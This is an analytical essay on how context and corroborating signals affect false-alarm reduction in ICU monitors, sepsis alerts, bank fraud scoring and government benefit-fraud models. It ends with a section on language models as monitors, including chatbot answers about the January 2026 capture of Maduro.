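The best program working in real time kept 92% of the true alarms and removed 88% of the false ones. Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest rhythm for the leading teams to judge. The test was somewhat easier than monitoring patients on a hospital ward, where a program would also have to handle doubtful cases. It included an alarm only if at least two experts had reviewed it and a two-thirds majority agreed on whether it was real.

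### When the emergency silences the second sensor

A simple rule that ignores the pulse whenever its signal is poor could discard evidence that the heart has stopped. A stopped heart produces no pulse to record, and a program that checks signal quality may classify the missing pulse as a failed finger clip. The rule that silenced the stall warning on Air France 447 had a similar flaw.

The contest's organisers anticipated this problem in the sample program they gave to competitors. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) explain in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* that the program suppressed a stopped-heart alarm only if a high-quality pulse signal showed that blood was still flowing. If the pulse signal was poor or missing, the alarm stayed on.

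The organisers also did not ask programs to use a patient's earlier alarms, and they took no more than three alarms of each type from any patient. A monitor could give less weight to an alarm if the patient's last ten were false, but the organisers warned that this might be dangerous, since a mistake about one alarm would carry over to the next. A real episode wrongly dismissed as a false alarm would count as a reason to dismiss another.

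### Thirty more seconds

In the contest's second event, programs could also use data from the 30 seconds after the alarm. The best entry in that event kept 99% of the true alarms and removed 80% of the false ones, compared with 94% and 77% for the same team's real-time entry.

However, three of the nine leading teams kept a slightly smaller share of the true alarms when they had the extra data. The second event also used only half of the test alarms, of which perhaps 80 were true, so 1% of those is about one alarm. The experts who labelled the alarms could look at what happened afterwards, which favoured programs that could do the same.

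Even so, waiting plausibly helps, because a burst of interference from movement often stops within seconds, and so do many true episodes that need no treatment. Waiting can therefore reduce unimportant alarms as well as false ones, which a second sensor can't do. The American standard for heart monitors allows about ten seconds between the start of an event and the alarm. Clifford and colleagues suggested reconsidering that limit if a 30-second wait proved clinically acceptable. A wait that long would be easier to accept for a short run of fast beats than for a heart that has stopped.

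### Better filters, and where they fail

More recent work uses VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals, about 29% of them true. The best real-time result on it so far is in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026). Their program used only the ten seconds before each alarm and scored 85.08 under the 2015 formula, against 80.08 for the previous best. It kept 95.8% of the true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were true, so it removed about 87% of the false ones.

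Much of the improvement came from adding a physical model of blood flow to the program's training. This model treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir that fills with each heartbeat and drains between beats. Besides classifying each alarm, the program had to use the model to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure. A loose electrode produces no matching pressure wave, so the training made the program less likely to rely on patterns that only a loose electrode would cause. The developers removed the reservoir model after training.

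They also tested what happens when the second sensor fails. Removing the finger-clip signal lowered the score by 4.85 points, and replacing it with random noise lowered the score by 6.42. For the blood pressure signal, the drops were 1.33 and 4.98 points. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that bad data from a corroborating sensor does more harm than no data, at least if the program can't recognise that the data is bad.

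Data from after the alarm still help. In the same comparison, a program from Farayola, Michael and colleagues' (2025) *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* used six minutes of data, including some from after the alarm. It kept 94% of the true alarms, and 95% of the alarms it kept were true. The two programs differ in other ways, so waiting for later data may not explain the whole gap.

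Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, let their program refer an uncertain alarm for review instead of keeping or suppressing it. They also set an error limit so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the alarms it suppresses should be real, assuming that the alarms are independent of one another. On the standard test, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the real ones. In the worst of three runs, it suppressed three of 137 real alarms.

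A limit of this kind can mislead because it caps the share of suppressed alarms that are real, while a patient would want to know what share of real alarms the program suppresses. When Syed and Yasaei relaxed the limit from 5% to 10% on a larger set of data, the number of real alarms silenced rose from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, or from about 2% to 16%, though the program met its limit both times. When false alarms are common, a program can suppress so many alarms that even a small share of errors means many missed events.

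The limit is also an average over all patients. The program was least reliable for the roughly 6% of alarms that came without a usable pulse or blood pressure signal to check the ECG against. Among these, 7.5% of the suppressed alarms were real (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% where every signal was present. Hospitals could refuse to suppress alarms for such patients, which would add few false alarms because there are so few of these patients.

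A filter that silences a few real alarms can still make patients safer overall if it reduces alarm fatigue enough that staff respond to more of the rest. Suppose staff respond in time to 90% of real alarms. If a filter silences 8% of real alarms, as the winning real-time program did in 2015, staff must respond in time to about 98% of the remaining ones to catch as many as before. If it silences 1.5%, they must respond to just over 91%. The smaller improvement is plausible, but the Swedish figures give little reason to expect the larger one for urgent alarms. Nobody has good data on this because, as Ferreira and colleagues found, studies of alarm management rarely measure what happens to patients.

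### Sepsis alerts that read the notes

Heart monitors check one measurement of the body against another. Sepsis alerts can also use doctors' and nurses' notes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and it contributes to about 11 million deaths a year. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but signs of sepsis such as fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes.

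Researchers at the University of California San Diego built a program called COMPOSER to predict sepsis up to four hours ahead from vital signs, blood tests, medication, existing illnesses, age and sex. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* that COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" when the data look erroneous or unlike anything in its training.

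In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared deaths before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The study was not randomised, the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and the researchers did not examine harm to patients who received an alert but had no sepsis. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, so COMPOSER alone probably did not cause much alarm fatigue.

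Most of its alerts were still false. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve it by adding a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The combined system is called COMPOSER-LLM.

Every hour, COMPOSER calculates a risk score from the structured records. If the score is at least 0.75, the system alerts the nurse whatever the notes contain. If it is below 0.5, nothing happens. If it is in between, the language model checks the notes for about fifty signs, including fever, chest pain and a history of substance abuse. For each sign, a search tool picks out the five most relevant passages. The model then outputs yes or no three times, and the system takes the majority answer.

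A calculator uses Bayes' rule to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can look like it, such as heart failure, a blood clot in the lungs and alcohol withdrawal. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model has found "suspicion of bacterial infection" in the notes.

The design limits how much context can affect alerts. A high enough score always produces one, so the notes can't explain it away the way exercises seemed to explain away every sign of war in 1973. The language model is also used only for a narrow task. When the researchers instead asked it directly whether a patient had sepsis, the system detected only 34.4% of cases.

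The calculator multiplies probabilities as if the signs were independent once the disease is known, the condition Kim and Pearl set out, but often they aren't. In a sample patient from *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM*, one blood pressure reading of 73/40 counted both as low blood pressure and as evidence of organ dysfunction. A raised white cell count contributed to inflammation, suspected infection and organ dysfunction. COMPOSER also had access to blood pressure and laboratory results, so when the notes agree with the risk score, both may reflect the same measurements.

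### What the notes added and what they removed

On the data the researchers used for development, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 27.2% to 57.3%, while sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases detected, fell from 76.7% to 72.8%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, that means about 151 fewer false alerts and about four more missed cases, or roughly 39 false alerts avoided for each extra patient missed. This would be an excellent trade if a missed case were five times as bad as a false alert, the ratio used in the 2015 contest, but a bad one if it were a hundred times as bad.

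The paper reports an evaluation on 2,500 emergency visits. Of these, 1,746 were from late 2023, including the month used for development, and 754 were from a silent trial in 2024, in which the system ran on live records but nurses did not see its alerts. The improvement held up on new patients in the silent trial, where the share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% to 58.2% and sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. However, the evaluation included only patients whose risk score had passed 0.5 at some point, so the sensitivity figures leave out any case of sepsis that COMPOSER missed completely.

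Sensitivity can also stay the same even when different patients receive alerts. COMPOSER alone had used a threshold of 0.6. In the new system, the notes can trigger an alert for scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and block one for scores between 0.6 and 0.75. The supplement gives results for several upper limits, using visits from October to December 2023. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

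| Scores for which the notes decide | Sepsis cases detected | Alerts that are correct | False alerts per 100 patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (alert at 0.6) | 72.9% | 22.6% | 250 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% | 249 |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 78.4% | 30.6% | 178 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% | 119 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 72.1% | 52.9% | 64 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% | 36 |

When the notes could only add alerts, the system detected about ten more sepsis cases per 100 with no increase in false alerts. Letting the notes also block alerts, up to a limit of 0.75, lost about ten cases and removed 185 false alerts. The researchers chose that limit, which kept sensitivity nearly the same as before the system used the notes, with far fewer false alerts. A hospital more worried about missed sepsis could have set the limit at 0.6 and kept the ten extra cases. Raising it to 0.8 looks unattractive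 because it avoids only about four more false alerts for each additional case missed.

The false-alert figures may be too low. Under the paper's scoring rule, an alert for a patient with sepsis was correct if severe sepsis ranked among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis was false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Taken literally, this rule leaves out alerts that nurses would have received for patients without sepsis when severe sepsis ranked second to fifth. *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, by Shashikumar and Nemati, describes an earlier version of the system that assessed sepsis without ranking other conditions. On visits from the same three months, 31.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 52.9% for the full system. The full system may have scored higher because it considered other diagnoses, but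 the scoring rule may also explain the difference.

### An alert that repeats the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects an infection usually writes it down. When a score is uncertain, COMPOSER-LLM sends an alert only if it finds evidence of that suspicion. The alert may then repeat a suspicion the doctor already has, while appearing to be a second opinion.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 20% and records a possible infection in a note, and an alert then fires. If the doctor treats the alert as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the estimate rises to 56%. If the alert fired only because of the note, the true ratio is 1 and the estimate should have stayed at 20%. In practice the ratio lies between 1 and 5, since the risk score also reflects blood tests and vital signs.

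The tests can't easily distinguish a useful alert from one that repeats what clinicians already suspect, because the researchers' definition of sepsis depends partly on that suspicion. A patient counted as having sepsis only if there was organ damage and clinicians had ordered a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. A system that learns from the notes whether doctors suspect an infection has therefore learned part of what it is being tested on predicting. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the tests would count an alert as false and the absence of one as correct.

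Among patients whose clinicians already suspected infection and had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, 55.4% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct without the notes. This is slightly more than the 52.9% COMPOSER-LLM achieved across all patients. Adding the notes for the smaller group raised the figure to 80.1%, with almost no loss of sensitivity. The notes therefore seem to contain useful information beyond the suspicion of infection, perhaps because they describe the conditions that mimic sepsis, although the scoring rule may again account for some of the gain.

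An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion of sepsis can still be useful as a reminder. Boussina and colleagues point out that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. If a doctor writes down a suspicion and then gets busy, an alert to the nurse may get the antibiotics started sooner. Staff would need to treat the alert as a prompt to act on the suspicion, not as a reason to be more certain of it.

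The opposite error is harder to notice. If a doctor has not thought of infection, the notes may not mention it, and the system may withhold an alert that would have raised the possibility. The lack of an alert then seems to support the doctor's view, much as the lack of a warning reassured Israel's commanders in 1973. In the sample patient's results, the language model answered "No" to a positive blood culture because the note contained no information about one, so it gave a missing test result the same answer as a negative one. Notes are also shortest early in a visit, when an alert could save the most time.

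### The alerts that staff never saw

To find out whether the remaining false alerts were useless, two doctors who were also study authors reviewed 50 of them. They agreed that 31 of the patients, or 62%, had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. The paper's abstract describes these patients as having infections, but the doctors had judged only whether there was reason to suspect one. They were likely to find suspected infection often, since the system looks for it before alerting on an uncertain score. Still, the review suggests that many of these patients needed a doctor's attention even though they did not have sepsis.

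*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that clinicians answered a smaller share of alerts with "no infection suspected" after two emergency departments replaced COMPOSER with COMPOSER-LLM. The share fell from 25–30% before the change (2,539 alerts) to 18–22% after it (1,978 alerts), a statistically significant drop.

This outcome closely matches the rule the new system follows. If a system checks that the notes mention a suspected infection, fewer people will reply that they don't suspect one. The result shows that, on a working ward, the language model can find the staff's opinion in the notes, but it is weaker evidence about whether that opinion was right.

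A nurse's dismissal of an alert is also not a reliable sign that the alert was useless. In the earlier study of COMPOSER, Boussina and colleagues examined how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with typical test results, their model predicted a wait of 14.5 hours if the nurse had answered "no infection suspected" and 7.7 hours if the nurse had promised to notify a doctor at once. Some patients in the first group therefore had sepsis that the nurse did not suspect. These patients stood to gain most from an alert, and a system that avoids sending alerts that staff will reject may stop sending alerts for them.

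The totals also don't show that staff received fewer alerts, because the first period lasted 20 months and the second lasted eight. The monthly number rose from about 127 to 247. The lower threshold of 0.5 could have caused this increase, but the two counts may not be comparable, because Boussina and colleagues had reported 235 alerts a month during the first five months.

The biggest gap in the 2026 comparison is that its main outcome leaves out patients whose alerts the system withheld, because clinicians can respond only to alerts that fire. The researchers also checked the median time to antibiotics, which fell from 140 to 112 minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a median can stay the same or improve while a few patients wait much longer. The slowest quarter of waits began at 249 minutes before the system changed and at 280 minutes afterward. That increase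 may be chance, but delays from withheld alerts would appear among these slowest waits.

The silent trial was a better place to look for them, because the researchers had both scores for every patient and could see which ones COMPOSER would have flagged but COMPOSER-LLM would not. The two doctors could have reviewed 50 of those patients as well.

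## Fraud detection in banks and benefit agencies

Hospital staff can examine a patient after an alarm to see whether it was right. A bank has a fraction of a second to approve or decline a card payment, and if it declines a legitimate one, it may never find out. It does have plenty of context from its records of what each customer has bought, where, and often on which device.

### Scoring a card payment

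When somebody pays by card, a program estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes a model at American Express that runs through more than 1,000 decision trees, which are chains of questions such as whether the customer has visited this shop in the last six months and whether the amount is fairly high. If the probability is above a threshold, the company declines the payment and texts the customer to ask whether they made it. Han, Jiang and colleagues report in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) that the payment company Ant International has to make the whole decision in less than a quarter of a second.

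About 15 in every 100,000 payments with European cards were fraudulent in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which Europe's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB) compile from the payment industry's figures. Suppose a program detects 90% of these frauds and flags one in a thousand honest payments. In a million payments, it catches 135 of the 150 frauds and flags about 1,000 honest payments. The program is 900 times as likely to flag a fraudulent payment as an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 900), but only about 12% of the payments it flags are fraudulent, because fraud is so rare.

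Declining all of these payments may still make sense for the bank. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, estimated what each kind of mistake costs a card-issuing bank. They assumed that the bank refunds any fraud it misses in full. When it blocks an honest payment, it loses a 1.75% fee, but half of these sales go through on a second try. A wrongly blocked payment therefore costs the bank slightly less than 0.9% of the amount on average, so blocking saves money when the chance of fraud is above about 0.9%.

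The customer and the shop would probably prefer a much higher threshold. Wedge and colleagues cite a survey in which 26% of shoppers whose cards were declined bought less from that merchant afterwards, and 32% stopped buying there. The bank's estimate leaves out these lost sales.

### What a card's history adds

In card fraud detection, the sensor reading is the payment data, including the amount, the time and how the terminal read the card. The outside context includes the customer's past spending, travel plans and usual devices, and what the bank knows about the merchant.

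Context such as location can greatly change the base rate of fraud. The EBA and ECB found that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 for domestic payments and 17 in 10,000 for payments outside the area, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 900 is correct 8% of the time for the former and 60% for the latter. The bank should adjust for location this way only if the program did not already use it to produce the alarm, since otherwise location would be counted twice.

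Part of the difference may come from weaker checks, since payments outside the area may not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. If the bank knows that a customer is travelling, a foreign payment is much weaker evidence of fraud, because most of an honest traveller's payments will be foreign too.

Wedge and colleagues measured what a card's history adds to fraud detection, using about 900 million payments made over roughly three years at the Spanish bank BBVA. Their software turned each card's past payments into features such as the average amount, the usual time between payments and the number of different merchants. They trained one model on 93 features of the payment alone and another on 236 features that included the history. They tested both on 1.85 million payments, alongside BBVA's existing system, which, like the first model, used only data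 on the payment itself.

| System | Threshold chosen to | Honest payments flagged | Frauds missed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | catch about 89% of frauds | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| Payment data only | catch about 89% of frauds | 162,302 | 5,061 | €915,129 |
| Payment data and history | catch about 89% of frauds | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| Payment data only | give large payments more weight | 214,705 | 4,607 | €877,447 |
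| Payment data and history | give large payments more weight | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

Adding the history removed two-thirds of the false alarms at nearly the same detection rate. But the model with history at first cost more overall than BBVA's system, because the frauds it missed were larger. The researchers then multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount, so that larger payments set off alarms at lower probabilities. This brought back many false alarms but gave the model the lowest overall cost of all. The paper's main result is that this version raised 54% fewer false alarms than BBVA's system. Because BBVA's system differed in other ways too, the comparison between the researchers' own two models, with and without the history, is better evidence about the effect of context.

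The test included only cards with at least one fraudulent payment. About one payment in 43 on these cards was fraudulent, compared with one in 7,350 across all of BBVA's data. Before the researchers adjusted for amount, 41% of the alarms from the model with history were real. If the model had the same detection and false alarm rates on all cards, only about 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

Han and colleagues have since tested a much larger model in live use at Ant International. It combines a payment's own details with past payments by the same customer, card and device, and with links between accounts. From June to October 2026, the company randomly divided payments between this model and two older ones. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments and blocked none. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for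 an older model built from decision trees. When the models began blocking payments, chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) were 28% lower by value with the new model.

The new model differed from the old ones in more than its context, so these gains don't show how much the context contributed. A separate test on stored data measured that contribution using average precision, a score that reaches 100% when a model ranks every fraud above every honest payment. Removing the past payments lowered the score from 3.89% to 1.06%, a larger drop than from removing either of the other inputs.

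Even with all this context, the new model missed about 70% of fraud when limited to flagging 0.5% of payments. Ant International's fraud rate is not public, but at the European rate, such a model would find 45 frauds per 5,000 alarms.

The bank Revolut has also built a model of whole customer histories. *PRAGMA* (2026) reports that the model's largest version had 16.7% higher precision and detected 64.7% more fraud than Revolut's existing baseline. The paper gives only relative figures, for commercial reasons, so the share of fraud detected may have risen from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 82%.

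### Spring 2020

A customer's spending history helps detect fraud only while their habits stay the same. In March 2020, as countries went into lockdown, people began stockpiling food at supermarkets they had never used and buying online what they used to buy in person. Tech Brew reports that this set off new fraud alerts at American Express. Staff overrode the model for certain kinds of payment that it would probably have treated as suspicious. The company was also about to introduce a new model. This normally takes about three months but took nearly a year, partly because the team had to rework a model built on pre-pandemic spending.

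Fraud detection software from Featurespace used to raise alerts for sudden rises in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies. According to *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, the company revised its models because such rises had become normal.

Suppose that before the pandemic, one fraudulent payment in 20 was a large purchase at an unfamiliar supermarket, compared with one honest payment in 1,000. Such a purchase would have multiplied the odds of fraud by 50. If lockdown raised the share among honest payments to one in 20 as well, the purchase would no longer be evidence either way. Lockdown mainly changed what honest behaviour looked like, so a bank that only lowered its base rate for fraud would still have wrongly treated these purchases as evidence of fraud.

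Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, show that a model can perform much worse on payments made after the period it was trained on. They trained a widely used kind of model on a French bank's online card payments from 2018 and 2019. On a measure close to average precision, it scored 18.7 out of 100 for one country and 34.8 for another when tested on other payments from the same years. On payments from 2020 and 2021, it scored 0.3 and 2.7.

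The pandemic probably doesn't explain all of this. The two periods came from separate datasets, fraudsters may have changed their methods, and this kind of score also falls when fraud becomes rarer. The researchers also tested programs that learn only what honest payments look like and flag whatever differs. Some of these lost much less of their accuracy, but they performed so poorly to begin with that the ageing model usually still beat them.

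Retraining on recent data helps, but collecting that data takes time. In ordinary times a delay matters little. When Wedge and colleagues updated card histories only every 35 days, the amount-weighted model's alarms were as precise as before, though savings fell by about €67,000. In late March 2020, a 35-day-old history would have covered only spending from before lockdown.

### When fraud looks normal

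Fraudsters can also copy the behaviour that a bank treats as reassuring. Han and colleagues describe "account nurturing", in which a fraudster builds up ordinary-looking activity before misusing an account. Egypt's repeated military exercises before the 1973 war similarly made its preparations for attack look routine. If nearly all honest accounts have six months of normal activity but only one fraudulent account in 20 does, that history divides the odds of fraud by about 20. If half of fraudulent accounts have been nurtured in this way, the same history only halves the odds.

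Other fraudsters work by trial and error. In one case from the same paper, a fraudster changed the card after a refusal but kept the same device and internet address. After a second refusal, the fraudster changed both the card and the device, and the third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. Each payment might have looked harmless alone, but the shared internet address connected them, so more context would have correctly raised suspicion.

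Context about the customer is least useful when a fraudster persuades the real customer to pay, because the device, location and password are all genuine. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* counts 248,070 such cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19% in a year. Losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell 5% to £703.4 million, but some of these payments also involved persuasion, since criminals often talk people into sharing one-time passcodes.

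Asking the customer to confirm the payment provides little corroboration in these cases, because the customer believes the payment is legitimate. Evidence about the recipient or the circumstances is more useful. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to a British bank branch about a demand for £15,000 more. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them. A program whose only context was that the customers were at their usual branch would have counted their location as evidence against fraud.

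### Michigan's unemployment claims

Context can also raise suspicion without any real evidence of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found that 93% had been wrongly judged fraudulent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

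A later review of other cases found fewer errors, but still many. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 fraud findings it had reviewed by then, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

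Suppose somebody earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports wages of $6,500, which averages $500 a week over the quarter, so the claimant appears to have earned $500 in every week of the claim. Somebody who had secretly kept working could have earned the same total, so the average is almost no evidence either way. The pattern is also ordinary, since many people who claim unemployment benefit have just lost a job. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging.

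MiDAS's output could become an official finding of fraud without a decision by staff, and the accused person had to challenge it. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, as it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

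Checking too little is also expensive. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later said that for about six weeks in April and May 2020, a processing-order error meant it could make a first payment on a claim before screening it for fraud. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the state paid up to $8.5 billion in fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021, and avoided paying an estimated $43.7 billion more. The processing error can explain only part of that loss, but the figures show why an agency would want automated screening. Michigan's agency could have used MiDAS to choose cases for staff to investigate, and asked employers for weekly wages before accusing anyone.

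### Nationality in Dutch benefit checks

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a risk model to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefits to check. The model scored claims every month before the benefits were due. Staff examined the claims with the highest scores and made the final decision.

The junior finance minister responsible told parliament that the model considered whether a claimant was a Dutch citizen (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Not being one raised the score, but could never get a claim selected on its own. Another indicator was the age of the claimant's citizen service number, which the office's documentation described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whose claims staff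 checked after selection from 2014 to 2019.

When the Dutch tax authority's model selected new claims for childcare benefit, the parents had to wait for their money, even before anyone had found a problem. Until the end of 2019, staff also applied the rules so strictly that they could stop the benefit and demand repayment over missing information or a small unpaid part of a parent's own contribution. The model was one part of a much wider scandal over how the authority treated parents who claimed this benefit.

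In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority called the tax authority's processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The tax authority should have removed these records in 2014, but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator also ruled against the model's citizenship indicator. In 2021 it fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

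### Can accurate context be impermissible?

Some people would defend using nationality if it predicted wrongful claims. Staff can check only a limited number of claims, and including a useful indicator in the score would help them find more wrongful claims and check fewer honest people. In addition, a high score in the Dutch system led only to a check, and a person made the decision.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 claims come from foreigners, and that 2% of foreigners' claims are wrongful, compared with 1% of citizens' claims. If staff check 10,000 claims at random, they will find about 110 wrongful ones. If they check all the foreigners' claims instead, they will find 200. But they will also delay 9,800 honest foreigners and no citizens, and miss all 900 wrongful claims from citizens. Citizens who learn of the rule could also cheat without fear of a check. The Dutch model combined many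 indicators, so its effect was less extreme, but the burden still fell more heavily on foreigners.

Opponents argue that it is unfair to burden an honest claimant because of what other people of the same nationality have done. The same objection applies to every base rate. An honest customer whose bank declines a payment abroad also suffers for other people's fraud. But the location describes the payment rather than the customer, who can often clear up the mistake by answering a text message. A claimant can't easily change nationality, and may wait a long time for money needed for childcare or rent.

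An agency could account for these harms by treating a false alarm as a more serious error, and so setting a higher alarm threshold, for people whom a delay would hurt badly. It could still use nationality if that were predictive enough. Anti-discrimination law can prohibit using nationality however predictive it is, which seems right when the state is deciding whom to suspect and most people in the suspected group are honest.

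The Dutch case is also a poor example of a system using accurate context. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and did not statistically correct for bias. It also found that officials had confused the risk of a mistake in a claim with the risk of fraud.

Removing nationality from the data would not have been enough, because the age of a citizen service number carries some of the same information. Ordinary payment data can similarly reveal something about income. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* suggests that fraud models may have flagged low-income shoppers more often in 2020, because these shoppers had mostly paid cash in stores before. This could happen at any bank that treated a short online history as suspicious, even if it did not record anyone's income.

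### Outcomes that nobody sees

The Dutch government later investigated how the model had affected claimants. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected almost 93,000 claims, and that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. That rate does not show that the model was good at finding problems, because under such strict rules many of the claims it did not select might also have failed a check. The study compared how staff treated the selected claims with how they treated others that the office had also considered high-risk, and found no sign that the model's selections had received harsher treatment. It did not assess whether the model had selected the right people, and only a random sample of all claims could have shown whether the model was any better than chance.

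Banks have a similar gap in their records. When a bank blocks a payment, it never sees whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Some customers reply to the bank's text message, but others use another card. Fraudulent payments that the bank approves may also go unreported, since some victims never notice a small payment or realise that someone has deceived them. UK Finance's totals include only confirmed cases.

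Even reported fraud can go unlabelled in the data. BBVA's records contained 122,913 reports of fraudulent card use, but Wedge and colleagues could match only 111,897 of them to a payment. If any of the payments behind the remaining roughly 11,000 reports were in their sample, the model would have been trained to treat them as legitimate.

The bank then trains its next model on this incomplete record. Suppose 1,000 payments of some kind include 25 frauds, or 2.5%, and the current model blocks 100 of the payments, 20 of them fraudulent. If the bank trains only on approved payments, it sees five frauds in 900, or 0.6%, and the new model will treat these payments as safer than they are. If it counts every blocked payment as fraud, it sees 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%, and the new model will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes.

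Ant International let its three models score payments for eight weeks without blocking any, then used customers' later disputes to identify the fraudulent ones. This method is expensive because it lets real fraud through. A cheaper method is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model would have blocked, and to give each one extra weight when training the next model.

In the earlier example, a bank that approved a random 1% of flagged payments would let through about 11 in every million payments, of which one or two would be fraudulent. According to UK Finance, fraudulent purchases made remotely with British cards averaged £132 in 2025, so this would cost the bank less than £200. In return, it would learn what happened to about ten honest payments it would otherwise have blocked. A large bank would soon have thousands of such cases, enough to notice if a pattern like stockpiling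 had stopped being a sign of fraud.

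## Language models as monitors

A bank chooses which records its fraud model receives, so its staff can list the context behind each score. Listing the context is much harder with a language model, because training on a vast amount of text gives it a broad picture of the world, including which countries are at war and what an ordinary network log looks like. This picture affects how the model interprets every input, even if nobody designed the system to use context.

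A monitor built on a language model therefore has an unwritten prior for almost any event. Engineers removed the earthquake history from the Virtual Seismologist by leaving a term out of a formula, but a language model's prior isn't a separate term that they can remove. The prior also reflects nothing after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end.

### The Maduro test

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an overnight raid on Caracas. A few hours later, reporters asked the free, default versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him, according to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

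ChatGPT denied the capture, answering "That didn't happen", and attributed the idea to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it. Claude's answer initially expressed doubt because the model had no record of such an event, but it then searched the web and summarised the morning's news. Gemini confirmed the raid and cited 15 sources.

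WIRED called this expected behaviour, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. But Claude's reliable knowledge ended only a few months later, so it could not have learned about the raid from training either. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January, after a web search, and attributes the earlier failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. OpenAI may have changed something in between, though, which weakens the evidence for inconsistency. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, found the problem apparently fixed within a couple of hours. Under either explanation, the failed answers were given without a web search.

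Perplexity's explanation is more worrying. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a less capable model. The system gave the question less scrutiny because it was surprising, even though it needed more.

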